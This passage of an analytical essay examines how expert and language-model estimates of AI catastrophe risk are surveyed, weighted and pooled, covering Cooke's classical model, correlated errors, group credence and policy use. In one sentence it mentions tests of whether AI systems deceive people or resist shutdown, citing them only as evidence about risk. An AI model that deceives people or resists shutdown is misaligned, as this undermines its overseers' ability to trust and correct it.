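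The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. AI Impacts concludes that safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for the 5%. This is a good argument about the median, but safety enthusiasts may still have raised the mean, which depends much more on the highest answers.

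The same result makes it harder to treat the 5% as expert judgment. The survey's example of "very little" thought was not being able to remember thinking about the subject, and an unweighted median counts such a person's answer as much as that of someone who has studied it for years. People who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. This could be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

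This difference looks much larger in one of the preprint's tables, where 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table lists a median of 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median would also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

### People who choose to work on AI

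People who think AI is safe are unlikely to make a career of making it safer, so we should expect a high median probability among safety leaders whether or not the danger is great. These leaders have also studied the arguments more closely than most people, and a survey can't separate the effect of that study from the effect of selection. One critic of the February 2026 poll estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organizers accepted that the event selected for certain views.

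Who chooses to work at an AI company can push the average estimate among its staff down or up. People who consider the work reckless may refuse to join or may resign, as Jacob Coxon did. A resignation like that lowers the average among those who remain, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Other people join because they are worried and hope to make the work safer. Employees also benefit if their company succeeds, which could make them reluctant to give a high estimate. The 2023 survey found a median of 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most powerful systems. In LEAP, 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

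Forecasters become superforecasters by being accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some qualify through Good Judgment Open, an online tournament about geopolitics, and research has found that superforecasters stay accurate on such questions over several years. That record is a better credential than a job title. But geopolitical questions mostly resolve within months, and the right answer is often that little will change. A forecaster who habitually expects little change would do well on these questions but could misjudge AI.

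### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model sets the experts' weights by testing them. The organizer asks them seed questions, whose answers the organizer knows and the experts don't. These are usually about quantities, and for each one the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below.

The three values divide the possibilities into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures how far the actual shares are from these:

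$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have fallen there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. With 20 seed questions, three experts might do as follows.

| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
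| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are concentrated in a smaller part of the possible range. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The pooled forecast is a linear pool with these weights, and the organizer chooses the cut-off that gives it the best score on the seed questions.

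The weights can be very unequal. Suppose all five experts on the panel are equally informative, but one is well calibrated and the other four are somewhat overconfident. The calibrated expert then gets ten times the weight of each of the others. With equal weights, the pooled probability of catastrophe was 19.2%. It falls to 7% if the calibrated expert is A, who said 0.1%, and rises to 52% if it is E, who said 70%.

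Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions. But the same paper criticizes studies that compared Cooke's weights with equal weights, because the pooled forecasts were scored with Cooke's own formula on the same questions used to set the weights. This may have favoured Cooke's method.

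*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that more seed questions make the scores more reliable but take up more of the experts' time. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. The gain from more seed questions was modest: the panel got 85.9% right with five per subject and 87.4% with fifty. It did slightly worse than under another method, global weighting, with five seed questions and slightly better with fifty.

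Seed questions also need to be independent. If they share a cause and it behaves unexpectedly, a well-calibrated expert will miss many of them in the same direction and look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent questions.

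### What could AI experts be tested on?

No seed question can be about human extinction itself, so an organizer would have to ask about something related. Questions about AI benchmark scores are an obvious choice because they resolve quickly and concern the same technology. But the scores share a cause, the overall pace of AI progress, so Calleo's warning applies to them.

The persuasion tournament is the closest thing to a test of whose forecasts are more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82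 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The overall tie hides differences between subjects. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
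| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They also expected too much progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields and were closer only in the one that moved quickly, so their AI forecasts are weaker evidence of insight into AI than the table alone would suggest.

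The choice of seed questions could therefore decide the result. For an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, the tournament's medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Equal weights give a pooled probability of 7.1%, and weights based on all 38 questions would give nearly the same. If an organizer instead starts with equal weights and updates them on only the four AI results, Bayes' rule makes each group's new weight proportional to the probability it gave those results. If the four results are independent, the experts' probability for the whole set was 65 times the superforecasters', so the experts get 98% of the weight and the pooled probability is 11.8%. If the four results all reflect one surprise about the pace of AI, the experts get 74% and the pooled probability is 9.4%.

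Performance weights assume that people who are good at short-run questions are also good at estimating long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. If that holds in general, performance weights won't raise or lower the pooled p(doom) on average, but they will make it depend on fewer people.

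A similar difficulty applies to a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The participants' median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which is a reason to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks. But someone who expects rapid progress and no catastrophe could have made the same forecasts.

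More relevant questions will resolve by 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP's experts give a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. These questions test people's views about how powerful AI will become and how governments will respond, and many arguments about catastrophe depend on both.

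### How many independent opinions does a survey contain?

People trust large samples because individual errors tend to cancel out. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) traces this effect to conditions Francis Galton described in 1907, under which people's judgments are largely unbiased and independent. Errors that everyone shares remain in the average, however many people answer.

Suppose that *n* people's errors all have the same variance, σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of *r*. An error here is the gap between a person's answer and the probability that all the available evidence would support. The variance of the error in their average is

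$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of people. The correlated group is therefore worth this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derives the same expression for how much more informative a group of similar experts is than one of them alone.

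| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A thousand people whose errors have a pairwise correlation *r* of 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent people. Adding more people can't raise that number above 1/*r*, which here is about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

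Correlation between experts also affects which pooling rule works best. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, multiplying the odds was as good as any method when the experts were independent, but it did much worse as the correlation and the number of experts grew. The plain average did poorly with independent experts but about as well as the best methods at a correlation of 0.5. If AI researchers have formed their views from the same literature, these results favour averaging their probabilities over multiplying their odds.

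A single survey can't show how correlated respondents' errors are, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the answers equally and leaves their spread unchanged. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the spread reflects only the part of the error that differs between people, which has variance σ²(1 − *r*). In the 2023 survey, the standard deviation for the general extinction question was 23 points. If the correlation was 0.3, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The survey's mean of 16.2% could then easily be 15 points off as an estimate of what the evidence supports, even though its standard error as an estimate of researchers' average opinion is only 0.6 points.

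The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but anyone who treats 1,321 answers as 1,321 independent pieces of evidence assumes a correlation of almost exactly zero. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the answers would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

Correlated errors also reduce how much more a large panel should count than a small one. Suppose an analyst wants to combine the 59 safety leaders, whose mean was 34%, with the 655 researchers who considered the next 100 years, whose mean was 14.4%. (The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ somewhat.) The average is 16% if every person gets equal weight and 24% if each panel does. If the errors within each panel have a correlation of 0.3 and the two panels are independent, the leaders provide as much information as 3.2 independent people, and the researchers as much as 3.3. The panels should then count almost equally,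 although one is eleven times the size of the other. An analyst who knows that one panel is more biased should weight them differently.

### What 241 language models agree on

Kauk's survey of language models from 33 developers is the clearest case of many answers with shared sources. The models' median answer was 10% and their mean was 10.2%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

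By the usual calculation, the standard error of the models' mean is 0.3 points, half that of the human survey, which had more than five times as many respondents. That calculation assumes independent errors, so the smaller figure does not show that the models' mean is a more precise estimate of the risk from AI. Models train on much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, all 241 together provide as much information as 1.1 independent respondents.

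Close agreement can even be a sign of dependence, since more strongly correlated answers tend to differ less. The answers of models released on or after March 5, 2026, had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for earlier models. Kauk suggests that the newer models may share more training data or similar alignment methods. Asking the same model again also adds little. Kauk ran every model five times to measure its answer more reliably, but that doesn't ensure the answer is correct.

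Some of the variation is harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, the typical answer rises from 7% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text they process) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. Kauk considers it possible that recent models base their estimates partly on information about their own capabilities, in which case their answers would add some evidence beyond the published estimates. One test would be to train models without any published estimates of AI risk and see whether they still answer about 10%.

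Until someone runs that test, adding the models to a pool of human experts would mostly count the same people again. If an analyst combined the models' answers with the 1,321 researchers' answers to the same question, giving each answer equal weight, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 15.3% and its standard error would shrink slightly, even though the models' answers may come partly from reports of that survey. The models could also influence future surveys, because researchers who ask a chatbot about AI risk before responding will often get an answer close to 10%.

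## Is the aggregate anyone's credence, a measure of the evidence, or a statistic?

The combined mean of researchers' and language models' answers would be hard to attribute to anyone, and the researchers' own mean of 16.2% raises the same difficulty. The 16.2% could be the credence of the researchers as a group, the credence a reader should adopt, a measure of the evidence about AI, or just a fact about a set of answers. Each reading has consequences that people can check.

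### Does the group act on the number?

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three things people might mean by a group's belief. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual opinions, such as an average. The members needn't know one another, and the attitude is undefined until someone chooses a pooling rule. A common attitude is one that every member holds, that every member believes the others hold, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right, with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. List thinks that courts, companies and states can be such agents, but that the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment can't.

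The five-expert panel's 19.2% is an aggregate attitude. It isn't a common attitude, because none of the experts holds it. It could become a corporate attitude if the five were an AI company's safety board, deciding together whether to release a model. They would need one probability to act on, even if none of them agreed with it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, describes a hiring committee whose three members rank four candidates. All three put Caleb third, but every other candidate is somebody's last choice, so the committee agrees to present Caleb as the best. Pettigrew thinks the committee then believes Caleb is the best candidate, although no member does.

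A group that acts on its credences also has to update them sensibly. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how a company board can lose money by always using the mean of its members' credences. Half of the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half reverses those numbers. Everyone considers the two factories independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves put the chance of that at 5/9, for an expected profit of about $560, so the board accepts.

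A year later, the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The mean probability that it will fail is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 in total and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result.

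The board loses because it goes back to equal weights after the anvil factory fails. If it followed Raiffa's theorem and changed the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, its probability that the balloon factory fails would drop to 4/9, and the second bet would cost too much. The logarithmic pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure 25%, so the board avoids the loss by refusing the first bet, although every member wanted to take it.

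Some overruling of this kind is unavoidable. Russell and colleagues prove that when two people pool their opinions on three or more outcomes, any rule that treats them equally and follows Bayes' rule must sometimes reject a probability they both accept. Their new argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is the only kind of rule that follows Bayes' rule when the group learns that some outcomes are impossible, never jumps in response to a tiny change in someone's opinion, and treats all outcomes alike. Its weights can be unequal, and they have to sum to one only if the rule must also return any set of probabilities that everyone shares. A board that has to act together and wants a fixed rule could reasonably find this persuasive if it can agree on a list of outcomes.

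The survey's respondents share no money and make no decisions together, so nobody could exploit them in this way. For the same reason, 16.2% isn't a credence they hold as a group. List likewise argues that a sample of opinion poll respondents isn't a unified agent, so nobody should be surprised if its aggregate opinions are inconsistent.

Pettigrew would like people to stop saying that groups believe things, because listeners often can't tell which members the speaker means, how many of them must agree, or whether the speaker has pooled their conclusions or their reasons. In one example, 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests, and each is convinced that the batch passed every test but one, a different one for each tester. No tester believes the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 of them believe the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say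 that this group believes the batch is safe, because the tests are what matter in this case.

That paper is about beliefs, but its warning also applies to probabilities. The statement "Experts put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%" is true of the median among 59 leaders at one summit, but many readers would take it to be about AI researchers, whose median for a similar outcome was 5%.

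### What would a reader have to believe?

A reader could also adopt the average as their own credence. The closest philosophical view is the equal weight view, which Russell and colleagues attribute to Adam Elga and David Christensen. It holds that when equally qualified people disagree, each should give everyone's credence, including their own, the same weight. Most readers of a survey aren't the respondents' equals on the subject, so they would leave out their own opinion and treat the respondents as one another's equals.

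Russell and colleagues point out that people who are equals about two claims should also be equals about combinations of them, such as whether both are true. Suppose a reader thinks that a machine learning researcher knows more than a diplomat about whether developers can control advanced AI, and that the diplomat knows more about whether governments would stop a dangerous project. The reader doesn't consider them equals on either question, so the equal weight view gives the reader no reason to average their probabilities of catastrophe, which depend on both.

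The reader also needs a reason for choosing a particular pooling rule. Someone who uses the mean, for example, might believe that exactly one respondent is right and that each is equally likely to be that person. Readers can test whether they hold such beliefs by asking what they would have done with a different result. Someone who accepts 16.2% but would have dismissed 60% isn't deferring to the researchers. That person may be rational, but their conclusion depends heavily on their own prior.

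In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes a less demanding way to respond to other people's estimates. He had long worried more about climate change than AI, while knowing that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. After Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and left mathematical research to work on AI safety, Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute and began studying the arguments. He had put this off partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether he could look his grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent the catastrophe if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years.

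Gowers took other people's concern as a reason to find out whether they were right, rather than adopting 30% or any average. A reader who does the same only needs to believe that some worried people may have noticed something the reader has missed. That reason to investigate is the same whether the survey's result is 5% or 16.2%, so the reader doesn't need a pooling rule.

Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation needs no estimate of the total risk if the reduction is a tenth of a percentage point. But if their work would remove one hundredth of whatever risk there is, the expected number depends on the total risk. It is about eight million if the risk is 10%, and only about 80,000 if the risk is 0.1%.

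### When the average moves but nobody changes their mind

It is reasonable to argue that an average of expert probabilities measures the evidence, because experts form their opinions partly in response to evidence about AI. More worrying evidence should therefore produce a higher average. But if the average measures the evidence, it should not change while the evidence stays the same.

Suppose half of a large panel puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half puts it at 30%. The mean is 15.5%, which is nobody's estimate. A year later, the organizers recruit a new panel from the same two camps, and 70% of its members give the 30% estimate.

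| | Half say 30% | 70% say 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| Median | Anything from 1% to 30% | 30% |

The mean rose by 5.8 points even though nobody in either camp changed their mind, because the worried camp's share of the panel rose by 20 points and the camps are 29 points apart. With 1,000 people on each panel, the rise would be more than nine standard errors, so an analyst would correctly rule out chance. Reporting that experts had become more worried would still be a mistake.

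Changes in membership can also hide a change of opinion. If new evidence doubled everyone's odds, the 1% camp would move to 2% and the 30% camp to 46%. The mean would still be 15.5% if the more worried camp's share of the group fell from 50% to about 31%.

This makes it hard to interpret the similar means, 15.7% and 16.2%, from the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, the organizers invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Opinion may have been stable, or a change in opinion may have roughly cancelled out a change in who answered.

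Asking the same people again solves this problem. It also removes a difficulty with priors, because the factor by which a person's odds change depends only on how that person interprets the new evidence. In the example, both camps' odds double, although they disagree about the risk as much as before. If the panel stays the same, the logarithmic pool's odds also double, and its probability rises from 6.2% to 11.6%. So a change in a fixed panel's answers can be a fair measure of new evidence even when the answers themselves are a poor measure of all the evidence.

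That works only if people change their answers because of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that published medians may become anchors. Forecasters in a later tournament could start from the previous median and adjust it slightly, especially if the organizers reward them for predicting one another's answers. The range of forecasts would then narrow even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

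Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much evidence for these probabilities to measure. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how large a catastrophic one would have to be. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament mostly justified their numbers with the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

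I think this shows only that the evidence doesn't determine a precise number. Tests of whether AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown are still evidence about the risk, even if nobody can say whether a given result should double someone's odds or raise them by a tenth.

An organizer could try to get closer to the evidence by letting experts learn from one another before averaging. Pettigrew describes a group's distributed knowledge in roughly this way, as a summary of the members' credences after everyone has learned everyone else's and updated on them. The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants came fairly close to this procedure, but the two camps still finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%. An average of their final answers would depend heavily on the organizers' decision to recruit eleven people from each side.

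### Whose answers does the statistic describe?

After Evan Hubinger's estimate had spread widely, Shendruk objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (September 2026) that p(doom) is not a statistic. Shendruk argues that nobody has measured or calculated anything, so a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and combining many of them only turns many baseless numbers into one.

That is right about Hubinger's figure, which is a credence. But a survey mean is a statistic, because the researchers measured people's answers. Shendruk also goes too far in arguing that experts guess no better than anyone else. On the persuasion tournament's resolved questions, experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public, though none of those questions was about extinction.

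The same article shows how easily the details of an estimate get lost. It first quotes Hubinger's figure correctly, as a chance over the next decade, but then describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance for the whole period would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

As a statistic, the 2023 mean describes the survey's respondents, who had published at one or more of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They know a lot about building AI systems, but most don't specialize in the dangers. AI Impacts reports that only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The population excludes people at AI companies who don't publish at these venues, along with most specialists in politics, war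 or public policy.

The survey question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the statistic doesn't show how much of the 16.2% is for extinction. Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists this among the survey's limitations. Some respondents mentioned other risks in written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those risks than about extinction. Headlines that give the survey's result as the chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misdescribe it, even when they quote the number correctly.

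### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

The Forecasting Research Institute mistook a statistic for a credence when it introduced LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, on November 10, 2025. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

The survey instead described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which is a forecast of how the panel will vote. People with very different views about AI could all have given that answer.

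| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The published interpretation was correct only for people like the one in the third row, who expect the panel to be unanimous and right. Even for them, 23% would be the chance that the rapid scenario is the best match of the three, not that everything in it comes true. Anyone who thought progress would fall short of even the slow scenario still had to assign the whole panel to the three options.

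Readers on an online forum pointed out the problem, and by early December the institute had corrected its report and its announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the 23% still mixes forecasts of a vote with ordinary probabilities, because at least one participant, a superforecaster, had misread the question in the same way as the institute, and others probably did too.

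The institute had a good reason for the odd wording, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. One critic suggested asking for both numbers, which would show what experts believe and still provide a forecast that can be scored.

Shares and probabilities can differ widely. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*, forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning the US presidency while projecting that she would get only 56–60% of the electoral college vote. In the LEAP figures, the probability could be as far below the share. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate. Someone confident of those shares would think "rapid"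 very unlikely to be the panel's most common choice.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise but think governments should ignore the results. Their main argument is that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them reasons they can examine, and "a group of experts guessed 5%" isn't such a reason. For example, a ban on releasing open AI models would harm the companies and researchers who use them. A policymaker would have to explain to them why the risk justifies that harm, and an average of unexplained guesses doesn't help.

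They also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score. With the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

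The test can be made easier than those numbers suggest. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either score. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about events that resemble human extinction, so the practical conclusion still holds.

Putting a number on the risk may not make communication clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission gave a p(doom) of 15% and described that as techno-optimistic. They think a techno-optimist's number should be about a thousand times lower. A number adds little if experts use it to express a vague fear and officials interpret it as a vague feeling.

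Grace, writing for AI Impacts, answers the complaint that such guesses lack a proper basis by arguing that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on the size of its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. If a restriction on AI would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects the restriction because no estimate is reliable still acts as though the risk were below 2%.

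Grace is right that governments can't avoid guessing, but that doesn't mean they should use the survey's number as their guess, and Grace doesn't ask them to. The FAQ calls the forecasts rough estimates and recommends urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues over acting on the exact figures. Grace's other reason for publishing the forecasts doesn't depend on their accuracy. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, and the survey showed that it was false.

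The two sides are closer on that use than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to using a number merely to signal that some experts consider the risk significant, although they doubt that this requires elaborate surveys. They also favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which a government can adopt without settling on a probability.

The main disagreement is about burdensome restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes them, so they examine reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons they might underestimate it. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. That seems a fair objection to the prediction. It is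 weaker against the argument about legitimacy, because a government may owe people an explanation for restricting them even if it doesn't owe anyone the same explanation for leaving them alone.
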